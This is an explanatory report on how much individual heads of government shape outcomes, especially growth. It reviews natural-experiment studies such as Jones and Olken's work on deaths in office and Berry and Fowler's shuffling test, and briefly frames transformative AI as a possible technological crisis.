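# How much individual heads of government shape outcomes in technological crises

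## What does it mean for a leader to change an outcome, and how could anyone tell?

Historians, political scientists and economists have disagreed since at least the nineteenth century about how much it matters who holds effective executive power in a country, whether as president, prime minister, monarch or party chief. The alternative explanation is structure: the institutions, parties, bureaucracies, firms, rival states and available technology that shape a country's fortunes whoever is in charge. The disagreement has practical consequences when a powerful technology arrives or fails and a government has days or months to decide what to do about it.

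Much of what happens during a leader's term would have happened anyway, but voters, journalists and biographers tend to credit the leader with it. Presidents are praised for a recovery or blamed for a slump depending on whether they took office at the bottom of a recession or the top of a boom. To say how much would have happened anyway, one first needs to define "changing an outcome".

In *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, the political scientist Fred Greenstein (1967) distinguished two tests that the field still uses. The action test is whether the outcome would have differed if the leader had not acted as he or she did. The person test is whether someone else in the same office, facing the same situation, would have acted differently. Greenstein called these "action dispensability" and "actor dispensability", though he conceded that the second term was loose, since the actor's personal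 characteristics are what may be dispensable. For a rough answer, he recommended imagining how the other available people would have performed under comparable circumstances.

Suppose engineers warn a prime minister that a dam above a city of 50,000 people will burst by morning. The prime minister orders an evacuation, the dam bursts, and nearly everyone survives. Without the order, thousands would have drowned. But almost anyone else who might have held the office, including the deputy prime minister and the leader of the opposition, would have given the same order after the same warning, so the outcome did not depend on who was prime minister. If the engineers had instead disagreed and put the chance of a collapse at one in ten, some politicians would have evacuated the city and others would have waited, so the outcome would have depended partly on who was prime minister.

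A leader effect is the difference in an outcome caused by one person holding office instead of another who might have held it. The answer to both tests must be yes, and the size of the effect depends on who the other person is. According to The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?*, the United States would probably have gone to war in Afghanistan under a President Al Gore, but not in Iraq. If that is right, the decision to fight in Afghanistan had large consequences but owed little to George W. Bush personally, while the Iraq war was a leader effect. But if the alternative to Bush is another hawkish Republican instead of Gore, the Iraq effect may be much smaller.

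The political scientist Stephen Dyson, drawing on Greenstein, describes two situations in which leaders are interchangeable. In routine business they act as functionaries. In some emergencies only one response makes sense, just as everyone runs for the door when the room is on fire (an image Dyson takes from Robert Jervis, a scholar of international relations). Many situations fall between these extremes and offer several reasonable options, and there different leaders will often choose differently. The idea is plausible but hard to apply after the fact. Greenstein warned that it is circular to argue that a situation was open to change because one person changed it. He also saw a bias in the opposite direction, because skilled leaders reshape the conditions they work under, and an analyst who treats those conditions as fixed will underestimate the leaders' influence.

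### Great individuals and historical forces

The older debate drew these distinctions less carefully, but its main positions still cover the possible answers. The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle, in *The Great Man Theory of History*, a set of extracts from lectures he gave in 1840, held that history is "at bottom the History of the Great Men who have worked here". He knew the objection that great men are products of their times, and that the same times would have produced a substitute for any of them. He replied that many ages had needed a great man, failed to find one and gone to ruin. In Greenstein's terms, Carlyle was claiming that no replacement was available. He did not count the ages that went to ruin or those that managed well enough without a great man.

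Leo Tolstoy took the opposite extreme in *War and Peace*, where he discussed Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 and called great men mere "labels giving names to events". He argued that Napoleon's order to advance would have come to nothing if enough corporals and sergeants had declined to serve, so a corporal's choice was as much a cause of the war as the emperor's. But Tolstoy grants that there would have been no war if Napoleon had not given the order, so the order passes the action test. Napoleon's choice also mattered more than any one corporal's, because thousands of corporals would have had to refuse together to prevent the war, while Napoleon's refusal alone would have been enough. Tolstoy's other points still hold: a ruler's power consists of other people's cooperation, and a ruler may be far less free than he feels.

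Karl Marx's *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852) is about the coup by which Napoleon's nephew had just seized power in France. Marx argues that people make their own history, but under circumstances "given and transmitted from the past". On this view, leaders do make choices, but only among the few options that others have left them. Marx rejected the excuse that an adventurer had caught the nation unawares. He asked how three swindlers could take a country of thirty-six million without resistance, and his explanation was that class conflict had exhausted every rival.

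In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) came closer to a theory of when individuals matter. Under legal authority, people obey an impersonal order of rules, and an official's commands bind them only within the scope of the office. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person because they trust in that person's heroism or exceptional gifts, and no formal rules, fixed areas of competence or career officials limit the leader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Weber's charisma as a disruptive, transformative force, whereas legal and traditional authority favour the status quo in ordinary times. It also says Weber hoped competitive elections would produce leaders strong enough to control the bureaucracy. So he did not think that modern states had made leaders irrelevant, or that they should.

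Of these positions, Weber's lends itself best to measurement, because it implies a pattern: leader effects should be large where constraints are weak and small where they are strong. Constraints here are the legislatures, courts, parties and other bodies that can stop or change what a leader decides. (A separate theory, about how parties and voters screen candidates before they reach office, leads to a similar prediction by another route.)

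For much of the past century, political scientists tended to explain outcomes by structural forces rather than by individual leaders. Byman and Pollack, two international relations scholars who wanted their field to study individuals again, list the reasons their colleagues gave. Many believed that pressures from the international system, domestic politics and institutions outweigh the influence of leaders. Others accepted that individuals sometimes matter, but thought their influence too irregular to support general theories. This second reason concerns what is convenient to study, so it gives no grounds for thinking that leaders' effects are small.

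### Why comparing leaders is not enough

Comparing countries' results under different leaders does not show whether a leader changed the outcome, for several reasons that together make up the selection problem.

Good times keep leaders in office. The economists Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, cite research showing that American incumbents win re-election more often in booms than in recessions, and that high growth makes coups less likely. Long-serving leaders would therefore tend to have better economic records even in a world where leaders had no influence on the economy at all. (The same paper notes a contrary finding, that growth does little to predict how long leaders in general survive.)

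Countries also choose leaders to suit the circumstances. Britain turned to Winston Churchill in May 1940 because the war was going badly, so the difference between British casualties under him and under his predecessor, Neville Chamberlain, mostly reflects the course of the war rather than either man's leadership. Comparing cautious and bold leaders in any crisis has the same problem if frightened voters prefer one kind to the other.

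Each country also has few leaders, which makes it easy to mistake a run of luck for skill. Only fourteen people have been president of the United States since the end of the Second World War, and most kinds of crisis have arisen under just one or two of them. Jones and Olken's data cover 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, an average of eight or nine per country.

### Three sources of chance

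Assigning leaders to countries by lottery would avoid these problems. Nobody can do that, but a natural experiment, in which chance rather than a researcher decides who is exposed to a cause, can sometimes partly replace it. Sieweke and Santoni's *Natural Experiments in Leadership Research* (2020) traces the method to John Snow's 1855 study of cholera in London, where neighbouring households drank water from rival companies, one of which drew it from a cleaner stretch of the Thames. The comparison is fair if people could not, or did not, choose their own group. Many economists call such studies quasi-experimental, although Sieweke and Santoni reserve the term for cases in which people do choose.

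Research on leaders relies on three sources of chance, one of which is death in office. When a leader dies of a heart attack or in a plane crash, the date has nothing to do with the state of the economy, so a sustained change in the country's fortunes just afterwards is evidence that the change of leader caused it. Jones and Olken based their study on such deaths and left out assassinations because these may result from the country's troubles. However, only the date of the handover is random, not the choice of successor. If a party replaces a dead leader with a loyal deputy who governs in the same way, little will change, and the researcher will find no effect even where leaders have great influence.

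Researchers can estimate the effect of a leader's death by comparing successful assassinations with failed attempts. They can't simply compare countries where someone shoots at the leader with calmer countries, because the two groups differ in other ways. Among leaders who are shot at, however, survival may depend on a difference of inches in the bullet's path. John F. Kennedy was shot and killed in 1963, while Ronald Reagan survived in 1981 after a bullet lodged about an inch from his heart. If successful and failed attempts are otherwise alike, differences in what follows them can be attributed to the leader's death. Because a failed attempt can have its own consequences, such as a crackdown, the comparison measures the effect of a successful attempt relative to a failed one, rather than to no attempt at all.

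Close elections are the remaining source. Suppose someone wants to know whether towns with doctors as mayors do better in epidemics. Towns that elect doctors by a landslide may be richer or more trusting of science, and might have done well under any mayor. But where a doctor won by 50.2% to 49.8%, rain on election day could have reversed the result. A close-election comparison contrasts places where one kind of candidate barely won with places where that kind barely lost. Researchers plot the outcome against the candidate's margin of victory and measure the jump at zero, a method called regression discontinuity. It is still rare in this field. Of the 87 leadership studies that Sieweke and Santoni reviewed, eight used it.

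National elections are too infrequent to supply many near-ties, so researchers mostly study mayors, governors and legislators and then have to argue that the results carry over to heads of government. The comparison also measures the effect of electing a kind of candidate, including other traits those candidates tend to share. Doctors who run for mayor may be older or less partisan than their opponents, and the estimated effect of electing a doctor will include those differences.

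All three methods produce averages over many cases, so they cannot show how Richard Nixon would have handled the Cuban Missile Crisis if he had won the close election of 1960, a question Dyson raises as an example of disciplined speculation. For single events, researchers can still only make informed arguments about the alternatives.

### How to express the size of a leader effect

A new leader may be better or worse than the old one. Across many deaths in office, the improvements and declines could cancel out, leaving an average change near zero even if leaders matter enormously. Much of the research therefore measures how much the changes vary.

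Suppose a country's economy grows by 3% a year on average. A strong leader adds one percentage point and a weak leader subtracts one. Good circumstances add two points and bad circumstances subtract two. Strong and weak leaders are equally common, and each kind is as likely to face good circumstances as bad.

| Leader | Circumstances | Growth per year | Distance from average | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
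| Strong | Good | 6% | +3 | 9 |
| Strong | Bad | 2% | −1 | 1 |
| Weak | Good | 4% | +1 | 1 |
| Weak | Bad | 0% | −3 | 9 |

The variance, which is the average of the squared distances, is 5. Its square root, about 2.2 percentage points, is the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from the average. The leaders' contribution has a standard deviation of one point, and so a variance of 1. Circumstances contribute the other 4, so the leaders' share of the variance is 20%.

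Even a small share of the variance can reflect a large effect. Having the strong leader instead of the weak one adds two points of growth every year, which makes the economy about a fifth larger after a decade. The share also depends on how much everything else varies. If circumstances moved growth by only one point either way, the same leaders would account for half of the variance without being any more able. A voter who judged by results would also prefer the weak leader in good times, with 4% growth, to the strong leader in bad times, with 2%.

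The quality of leaders varies by degree, so researchers often report how much an outcome changes when quality rises by one standard deviation. If quality follows a bell curve, a leader one standard deviation above average is better than about 84% of leaders.

Even a leader's modest effect can grow over time. The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* reports that some studies put the effects of leadership in companies and laboratory experiments at 10% or 15%. It also notes that foreign policy is path dependent, so a small early difference can change the course of later events. Yearly growth figures capture little of this long-term effect.

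### Technological crises and transformative AI

A technological crisis is a period in which a new or failing technology forces a government to make urgent, high-stakes decisions under uncertainty. Examples include the crisis created by the first nuclear weapons and the 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima power plant. The COVID-19 pandemic is a less clear example, since the danger came from a virus and the new technology, above all the vaccines, was part of the response. This report includes it because almost every government faced the same problem within a few months, which makes comparison easier than it is for a single accident or standoff.

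Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition depends on the AI's effects, so it doesn't require a system to resemble a human mind, and it excludes a highly capable system that hardly anyone uses. The change need not happen all at once, so more than one leader could be in office during it.

A crisis can increase or reduce how much an individual leader matters. Emergencies often loosen constraints, which according to Weber gives the leader more room to act. But urgency can reduce the leader's influence by limiting the options. If a dam is certain to burst by morning, the only sensible order is to evacuate. With a new kind of AI model, a government is more likely to have months to act, several defensible policies and experts who disagree. Dyson expects different leaders to make different choices under those conditions.

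## What happens to economic growth when a leader dies in office?

Growth is a demanding test of whether leaders matter, because it is easier to believe that one person can change a tariff than a whole economy. Jones and Olken expected to find an effect only on narrower policies, and were surprised to find one on growth too.

Growth changed sharply after some leaders' deaths. Samora Machel became president of Mozambique in 1975, set up a one-party communist state and nationalised all private land. Most Portuguese settlers fled and a guerrilla insurgency began. Growth averaged −7.7% a year until Machel died in a plane crash in 1986. His successor moved towards free markets, multi-party democracy and peace with the insurgents, and growth averaged 2.4% a year from then on. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death in 1976. Either change could be a coincidence,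 though, and growth hardly changed after many of the other deaths in the data.

Of the 1,108 leaders in the study, 105 died in office: 65 from illness, 28 by assassination and 12 in accidents. Heart disease was the most common illness, and eight of the accidents were air crashes. Jones and Olken excluded the assassinations because the country's troubles may have prompted them. Of the remaining 77 deaths, 15 lacked adequate growth data and five came too soon after another leader's death in the same country, which left 57 to study.

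The design depends on the timing of these deaths being unrelated to the economy. Jones and Olken tested this and found that none of growth, investment, trade or government spending in the previous year predicted a leader's death. Exchange rates were unusually steady before deaths, but only because a few huge devaluations happened to fall in other years. Some "natural" deaths may also have been murders. Sani Abacha of Nigeria officially died of a heart attack in 1998, but some people say he was poisoned. Leaving out heart attacks or air crashes, the two causes that attract the most conspiracy theories, did not change the results much.

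### Five years before and five years after

Comparing average growth over the dead leader's whole term with average growth over the successor's would bring back the selection problem. Only the date of the death is random, not the date when the dead leader took office or the date when the successor leaves.

Jones and Olken therefore compared growth over two fixed periods, the five years before the year of the death and the five years after it. They left out the year itself so that the immediate turmoil of a handover would not distort the comparison. Periods of three or seven years gave similar results.

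For each death, they squared the change in average growth and divided it by the squared change that the country's ordinary ups and downs would typically produce. The statistic J is the average of these ratios across all the deaths. If leaders make no difference, J should be close to 1. If they do, growth should change more than usual when one leader replaces another, and J should be higher.

| Periods compared | J | Chance of a J at least this high if leaders make no difference |
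|---|---|---|
| Five years either side of the death | 1.312 | 5.7% |
| Later period starts one year later | 1.272 | 8.5% |
| Later period starts two years later | 1.308 | 6.7% |
| Placebo: both periods five years earlier | 0.841 | 79.5% |
| Placebo: both periods six years earlier | 0.986 | 50.3% |

The second and third rows test whether a disrupted handover, rather than the new leader, explains the result. If it did, J should fall towards 1 when the comparison skips the first year or two, but it barely changes. The placebo rows apply the same method to dates on which no leader in the sample died. If the method produced apparent leader effects at any date, J would be above 1 in these rows too, but it stays below 1.

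The main result narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Jones and Olken also ran a second test that makes no assumptions about how growth behaves and ranks the change in growth at each death against changes in the same country at other times. On this test, chance would produce so strong a result 1.7% of the time, but 17.2% of the time if the period after the death is set to start two years later. The evidence is stronger for the 47 leaders who had been in office for at least two years. For them, J is 1.392, and chance would produce so strong a result 3.9% of the time on the first test and 0.4% on the second. That makes sense, since a leader who dies after a few months has had little time to affect anything.

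### From J to percentage points of growth

Turning J into an effect size takes a simple model. Growth in any year is the sum of the country's normal rate, the leader's contribution and luck. The model has four quantities:

- θ (theta) is the extra annual growth from a leader whose quality is one standard deviation higher.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of luck from year to year, about 6 percentage points in these countries.
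- T is the number of years in each period, here five.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the quality of the dead leader and that of the successor. It is 1 if they are always equally good, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites.

Luck partly evens out over several years, so its variance in a five-year average is σ²/T, or 36/5 = 7.2. The change between two such averages includes the luck in both, so its variance is 2σ²/T, or 14.4. The standard deviation is the square root of 14.4, or 3.8. So even if leaders had no influence, a country's average growth would typically change by almost four percentage points from one five-year period to the next.

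A change of leader adds to this. The difference in quality between two leaders has a variance of 2(1−ρ), so it adds 2θ²(1−ρ) to the variance of the change in growth. The country's normal rate is the same in both periods and cancels out. J is the total variance divided by the part that comes from luck:

J = [2σ²/T + 2θ²(1−ρ)] ÷ [2σ²/T] = 1 + Tθ²(1−ρ)/σ²

Solving for θ gives:

θ = σ × √[(J−1) / (T(1−ρ))]

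With J = 1.312, T = 5, σ = 6 and ρ = 0, θ is 6 × √(0.312/5), or about 1.5 percentage points a year, close to the 1.47 that Jones and Olken report. An economy that grows 1.5 points faster for ten years ends up about 16% larger than it would have been.

An effect of this size is still hard to see in any one country, because it raises the typical change in growth only from 3.8 points to about 4.3. The test therefore needs dozens of deaths, and even with 57 the estimate is very uncertain. A rough 90% range for θ, based on the same probability distribution as the main test, runs from zero to about 2.5 points.

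The estimate also depends on ρ, the correlation between successive leaders' quality, which nobody has measured. Jones (2008), in *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, notes that the 1.5-point figure assumes that each leader's quality is independent of the last one's. If successors were always the exact opposite of their predecessors, an effect of about one point would produce the same J. But successors probably tend to resemble their predecessors, since they often come from the same party or family. In that case, the change in growth after a death reflects only part of how much leaders can differ, and the true θ is larger, at 2.1 points if ρ is 0.5 and 3.4 points if it is 0.8. Jones and Olken therefore regard their figure as conservative.

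The typical effect on annual growth of replacing a dead leader with their successor does not depend on ρ. The extra variance at deaths is 14.4 × 0.312, or about 4.5, and its square root is 2.1, so the change of leader typically raised or lowered annual growth by about two percentage points. This is closer to a comparison between one leader and a realistic alternative. But it applies to successors who took over after a death, and the gap between two rival candidates in an election could be larger or smaller.

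### Why a new leader does not help on average

Across the 57 deaths, the average change in growth was −0.10 percentage points, almost zero, because increases after some deaths nearly cancelled out decreases after others. The evidence that leaders matter comes entirely from the size of the individual changes. It shows that leaders differ, but gives no reason to expect that replacing one with a typical successor will raise growth.

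Jones and Olken were more optimistic about removing autocrats in their early drafts. Their December 2003 draft reported that growth usually picked up considerably after an autocrat died. By July 2004, they had softened this to say that such deaths appeared to lead to improvements. In the 2005 version, growth rose by 0.4 points on average after the death of an autocrat and fell by 0.5 after the death of a democratic leader, but the difference was not statistically significant.

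They also found that neither the leader's age nor the length of time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall. If power corrupts, as Lord Acton thought, long-serving leaders should get worse and their deaths should help the economy, but if secure rulers plan further ahead, as some economists have argued, their deaths should hurt it.

The near-zero average is further evidence against the idea that disruption explains the results. Turmoil after a death would presumably lower growth more often than raise it, so lasting damage should have pulled the average well below zero. One would also expect the worst turmoil in autocracies, where the rules of succession are often unclear, and there growth rose slightly. A cost confined to the year of the death is still possible, because the comparison leaves that year out. (Two political scientists, Berry and Fowler, later made a separate check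 for handover costs.)

The leaders who died in office were also eight years older than the typical leader in power, which could bias the estimate, although they governed broadly similar kinds of countries in similar periods. Some old or sick leaders have already handed most decisions to others, so their deaths may change little. If so, the study underestimates the influence of leaders in their prime. But an old autocrat who has outlasted every rival may have more power than a younger one, which would bias the estimate the other way. Age does not predict whether growth rises or falls, but this finding cannot settle the question because older leaders could still have larger or smaller effects in both directions.

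### Autocrats and democrats

Jones and Olken then divided the leaders by regime type using Polity IV, which scores countries' political institutions from autocratic to democratic. For the 29 autocrats, J was 1.621, which implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points. For the 22 leaders of democracies, J was 1.000, the expected value if leaders had no effect.

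The pattern within autocracies was similar. Growth changed sharply after the deaths of the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, but there was no detectable change after the deaths of the 15 whose countries had parties. Effects were also much stronger where there was no legislature. This fits Weber's view that individuals matter most where institutions are weak, although nine deaths is a very small sample.

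Jones and Olken found no leader effects in the poorest third of countries, even though 11 of the 15 leaders there were autocrats. They cautiously suggest that a ruler may be unable to do much good or harm if the state barely works. On this view, leaders have influence only when the government can carry out their orders and nobody can block them.

The result for democracies is weaker than it looks. Jones and Olken wrote that changes of leader in democracies "appear to have no effect on economic growth". Three years later, Jones wrote more cautiously that the hypothesis of no effect "cannot be rejected" there. The economists William Easterly and Steven Pennings warn in *Shrinking dictators* (2017) that 22 deaths may be too few to reveal an effect.

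A rough calculation supports them. Suppose leaders of democracies had an effect of 1.5 points. If growth were as volatile in democracies as in the whole sample, a test on 22 deaths would miss the effect about three times in four. Easterly and Pennings (2020) found in *Leader Value Added* that growth is steadier in established democracies than in autocracies, which makes leader effects easier to detect. But even if the standard deviation of random variation in growth were 4 points instead of 6, the test would still miss the effect about two times in five.

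The difference between autocrats and democrats is also uncertain. If the true J were the same for both, samples this small would still show autocrats ahead by at least this much about one time in eight. A democracy's governing party usually replaces a dead prime minister with a like-minded colleague, which would hide some of the leader's effect.

The growth figures themselves have a more serious problem. Jones and Olken took them from the Penn World Table, a widely used database that adjusts national income for differences in prices between countries. *Is Newer Better?* (Johnson, Larson and colleagues, 2009) compared version 6.1 of the table with version 6.2, which came out four years later and used the same international price data. Among 40 African countries, Equatorial Guinea had the slowest growth between 1975 and 1999 in version 6.1 and the second fastest in version 6.2. Revisions were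 largest for small countries and for growth over single years. Averaging over longer periods removed much of the disagreement, so Jones and Olken's five-year averages reduce the problem somewhat, though less than averages over decades would.

According to Easterly and Pennings, the split reversed when Johnson and colleagues re-ran the leader study with version 6.2 of the data: leaders of democracies now affected growth and autocrats did not. A difference that reverses after a routine data revision is weak evidence about political systems. The overall finding that leaders differ is better supported than any claim about where they differ most.

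### What else changes when a leader dies

If leaders affect growth, they presumably do so through policy, and Jones and Olken used the same ranking method to look for changes in several policies. The clearest result was that inflation changed more than usual after leaders' deaths. Chance would produce so strong a pattern only 0.6% of the time. The effect appeared only after the deaths of autocrats. The broad money supply also changed, especially under autocrats. One likely reason is that an autocrat can often tell the central bank what to do, whereas many democracies have made theirs independent.

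One test showed substantial changes in government spending and the other showed little. Jones and Olken found no significant overall change in the growth of trade. They also found no effect on tariffs, though they had tariff data for only 16 of the deaths. So among the policy outcomes, the evidence is strong only for inflation, which probably cannot account for the whole effect on growth. Much of what Machel and Mao did to their economies, such as nationalising land or collectivising farms, would not show up directly in any of these measures.

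Jones and Olken also found no unusual change in armed conflict, whether they looked at all conflicts or only at those inside a country. They had data for 55 of the leaders and scored each year from 0 for peace to 3 for a conflict with more than 1,000 deaths. Because wars are rare, 55 cases might be too few to detect even a large influence on decisions about war. Their later study of assassination attempts is better suited to the question.

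### Educated leaders

Knowing that leaders differ is of little use to voters or parties unless they can tell in advance which ones will do well. In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011) studied education, which anyone can check before a leader takes office. They extended the method to more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004, using changes of leader that followed a natural death or a terminal illness. They confirmed that leaders matter for growth and found that growth was higher under more educated leaders.

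Besley and colleagues report that growth fell by an average of 0.713 percentage points after the departure of a leader with a postgraduate qualification, such as a doctorate or a law degree, but by only 0.05 points after the death of a leader without one. Few people have more education than the first group, so their successors usually have less, and growth should fall if education, or something related to it, helps. The difference between the two groups, about two-thirds of a point a year, would make an economy roughly 7% larger after a decade.

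This does not show that sending future presidents to graduate school would raise growth, because only the timing of the leaders' deaths was random, not their education. Leaders with doctorates may also be more ambitious, come from richer families or have better advisers, and any of these could be the cause. Countries may also be more likely to choose highly educated leaders when the economy is doing well, in which case growth would tend to return to normal after they left, whoever replaced them.

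If degrees reliably go with good economic management, voters can use them as a clue when choosing a leader, even if the studying itself achieved nothing. But the clue is weak. A postgraduate degree is associated with two-thirds of a percentage point of extra growth, about a third of the two-point gap that typically separated a dead leader from the successor in Jones and Olken's data, so most of what makes one leader better for growth than another must come from something other than degrees.

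## How much of a country's growth can be credited to its leader?

Deaths in office allow a fair comparison, but they are rare. *Leadership or luck* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) introduces a test that uses every leader and every year.

Average growth under each leader would account for a good deal of the variation in growth even if leaders had no influence. The simplest approach, which is to calculate that share and credit it to leaders, can therefore be misleading. An average over a two-year term mostly reflects the luck of those two years. Booms and slumps also tend to last several years, so some leaders govern mostly in good times and others mostly in bad. Berry and Fowler demonstrated the problem with data on jobs in large American cities. When they put each city's mayors in a random order, so that many years went to the wrong mayor, the averages for these imaginary terms still accounted for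 61% of the variation in employment growth.

### Shuffling the order of leaders

Their solution was to compare the real terms with imaginary ones, in four steps:

1. Calculate average growth under each leader and measure how closely these averages fit the yearly figures. The measure, r², is the share of the total squared variation that the averages account for.
2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each country. Each leader keeps the same number of years, in one unbroken term.
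3. Calculate r² again for the shuffled terms.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times (1,000 for national leaders) and count how often the shuffled r² is higher than the real one.

Short terms and long booms improve the fit of the shuffled terms as much as that of the real ones. But if leaders matter, growth should tend to shift when one leader replaces another, so the real terms should fit better than most of the shuffled ones. The shuffling has to keep each term's years together. Scattered years could not line up with a long boom, so the real terms would fit better even if leaders had no effect.

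Suppose a country has two leaders in three years. Growth is 5% and 4% in the first two years, under leader A, and 1% in the third, under leader B. A's average is 4.5%, and growth differs from it by half a point in each of A's years, so the squared differences add up to 0.5. The squared differences from the country's overall average of 3.3% add up to 8.67. The leaders' actual terms therefore have an r² of 1 − 0.5/8.67, or 0.94. The only other possible order puts B in the first year and A in the last two. A's average is then 2.5%, the squared differences from it add up to 4.5, and r² falls to 0.48.

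The real order fits better, as expected if A and B differ in ability. But with only two possible orders, it would fit better half the time by chance. The test is informative only with many leaders and countries, and only if leaders' terms differ in length. If the example had four years and each leader served two, swapping the leaders would not move the handover, so r² would not change. The test also measures growth only during a leader's own term, so a reform that raises growth ten years later is credited to a successor.

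### Results for national leaders

Berry and Fowler applied the test to growth between 1876 and 2010, after subtracting each year's worldwide average. They also ran it separately for the 29 countries that were always autocracies, the 35 that were always democracies and the 89 that switched at least once.

| Countries | Real r² | Average shuffled r² | Shuffles that fit better than the real order |
|---|---|---|---|
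| All | 0.275 | 0.244 | 0.3% |
| Always autocracies | 0.176 | 0.149 | 5.3% |
| Always democracies | 0.389 | 0.391 | 50.6% |
| Switched | 0.278 | 0.240 | 0.6% |

Across all countries, only 3 of the 1,000 shuffles fit better than the real order, which is much stronger evidence that leaders matter than the deaths alone provide. Among democracies, the real order fit no better than a typical shuffle.

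The gap between 0.275 and 0.244 understates the influence of leaders, because a shuffled term usually overlaps with parts of real ones and so picks up some of the real leaders' effects. To estimate the true size, Berry and Fowler simulated data with leader effects of known sizes and looked for the size that would produce the observed gap. They concluded that differences between leaders explain about 24% of the variation in growth within countries.

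### Is it really a quarter of the variation?

The 24% figure is easy to misread as a share of the variance. Growth within countries has a standard deviation of 6.0 percentage points, and Berry and Fowler apparently multiplied this by 0.24 to conclude that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 points a year. If 24% were a share of the variance, the calculation would be √0.24 × 6.0, which gives 2.9 points, about twice as much.

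The description of the simulations suggests a different reading. Each simulated growth figure was the sum of luck, with a standard deviation of 1, and a leader's contribution, which also had a standard deviation of 1 before Berry and Fowler multiplied it by some number. They write that leaders explain a tenth of the variation when this number is one-ninth. That is true of standard deviations, since 1/9 is a tenth of 1 + 1/9, but the leaders' variance would be 1/81, or little more than 1% of the total variance. For leaders to explain a tenth of the variance, the number would have to be one-third.

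On this reading, "24%" means that the standard deviation of leaders' contributions is 24% of the sum of the standard deviations for leaders and luck. The standard deviation for leaders is therefore 0.24/0.76, or 0.32, times that for luck. Leaders then account for 0.32²/(1 + 0.32²), or about 9%, of the variance. A leader one standard deviation above average adds √0.09 × 6.0, or 1.8, percentage points to annual growth.

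The paper might describe the simulations loosely, and its supplement does not explain the conversion, but the published results fit the second reading much better. In theory, the gap between the real and shuffled r² should grow in proportion to the leaders' share of the variance. The gap is 41% larger for countries that switched (0.038) than for autocracies (0.027). The paper's percentages for the two groups, 26.3% and 22.7%, differ by only 16%, but converting them as above gives 11.3% and 7.9% of the variance, a difference of 42%.

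The study's best estimate is that leaders account for about a tenth of the variance in growth within countries, and that a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality adds a little under two percentage points to annual growth. The second figure is still close to Jones and Olken's estimate of 1.5 points, which came from a very different method. The same correction gives 2.1 points for autocracies and 2.0 for countries that switched, so the two groups hardly differ.

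The correction also changes how sensitive the test appears. Berry and Fowler report that the test usually misses effects of "5%", detects effects of "15%" in most of their datasets and almost never misses effects of "25%". The table converts these figures, using the 6.0-point standard deviation for all countries.

| Figure in the paper | Leaders' share of the variance | Extra annual growth from a leader one standard deviation better | Does the test detect it? |
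|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.3 points | Usually not |
| 15% | 3% | 1.0 points | In most datasets |
| 25% | 10% | 1.9 points | Almost always |

Raising growth by 0.3 percentage points a year would be well worthwhile, since it would make an economy about 2.4% larger after eight years, but the test would probably not detect an effect of that size.

### Costly handovers and popular booms

Disruptive handovers can't explain why leaders' real terms fit the growth data better than shuffled ones. If every handover lowers growth in the new leader's first year, each real term contains exactly one such year, which makes leaders' averages more alike. Shuffling the years puts several of these bad years in some terms and none in others, which spreads the averages out and raises the shuffled r². Disruptive handovers therefore make leader effects harder to detect.

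In their supplement, Berry and Fowler simulated countries where all leaders were equally able but handovers were disruptive. Their own test rarely reported false leader effects unless the disruption was enormous, whereas a test "in the spirit of" Jones and Olken's often did. The comparison is harsh on Jones and Olken, though, because the simulated version of their test uses the change in growth from one year to the next, while they compared five-year averages and left out the year of the handover.

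Unlike the study of deaths in office, the shuffling test is exposed to the selection problem, because voters or generals may remove leaders after bad years. In a simple model in the supplement, leaders can serve at most two terms, and voters dismiss anyone whose first term goes badly. The test then finds too many leader effects if good terms are more common than bad ones, and too few if they are rarer.

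The link between growth and survival in office is weak. About 19% of national leaders lose office in a typical year, and Berry and Fowler found that annual growth one standard deviation higher lowers that chance by only 2.4 percentage points. When they built this link into simulations where leaders had no effect on growth, the test wrongly reported a leader effect 5.5% of the time, barely above the 5% false-positive rate it is designed to have. The weak link doesn't rule out the common view that the economy decides elections, because most years have no election and term limits remove popular leaders too.

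### Governors and mayors

American states and cities offer another way to study the effects of elected leaders, since they share a currency, a constitution and a national economy. Berry and Fowler found no evidence that state governors affect incomes or employment. They did find effects on the revenue states raise themselves, the federal aid they receive and property crime. The results for spending and violent crime also suggested effects but missed the usual 5% threshold. With seven outcomes, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time, but three would be much less likely.

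These differences hardly changed when Berry and Fowler removed the average difference between Democratic and Republican governors. They must therefore come mostly from how governors of the same party differ in priorities or skill.

For state employment, leaders' actual terms fitted the data worse than 99.8% of the shuffled terms did. A real leader effect can only improve the fit of the actual terms, so Berry and Fowler count this result as no evidence of an effect. But chance would produce a fit this bad only about one time in 500, so the test's assumptions may not hold for state employment.

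They found no evidence that mayors affect incomes, employment, the number and pay of city workers, or either kind of crime, based on complete records for 70 of the 100 largest American cities. One might expect mayors to affect crime, since they usually appoint the police chief. The result was the same in cities where the mayor has more independent authority. The study could have missed modest effects, because the data on mayors are thinner than those on national leaders and the income and employment figures cover whole counties. Even so, the pattern from mayors to governors to autocrats suggests that leaders' influence depends on what their office controls.

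### Which leaders were good for growth?

These tests can show whether leaders differ, but none can identify the good ones. Easterly and Pennings tried to identify them among all national leaders since 1950, using a method from research on schoolteachers.

Easterly and Pennings estimate a leader's effect on growth by adapting a method used to rate teachers. A class may do well in an exam because of a good teacher, a good school or luck on the day. Researchers who rate teachers therefore compare the class average with what they would expect of that school, then "shrink" the difference towards zero, shrinking it more when they have only a few noisy results. In Easterly and Pennings's version, the leader replaces the teacher, the country replaces the school and yearly growth replaces the exam results.

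They first subtract average growth in the leader's region in each year, so that nobody gets credit for a regional boom. Then they calculate:

estimate = ψ × (growth under the leader − γ × growth under the country's other leaders)

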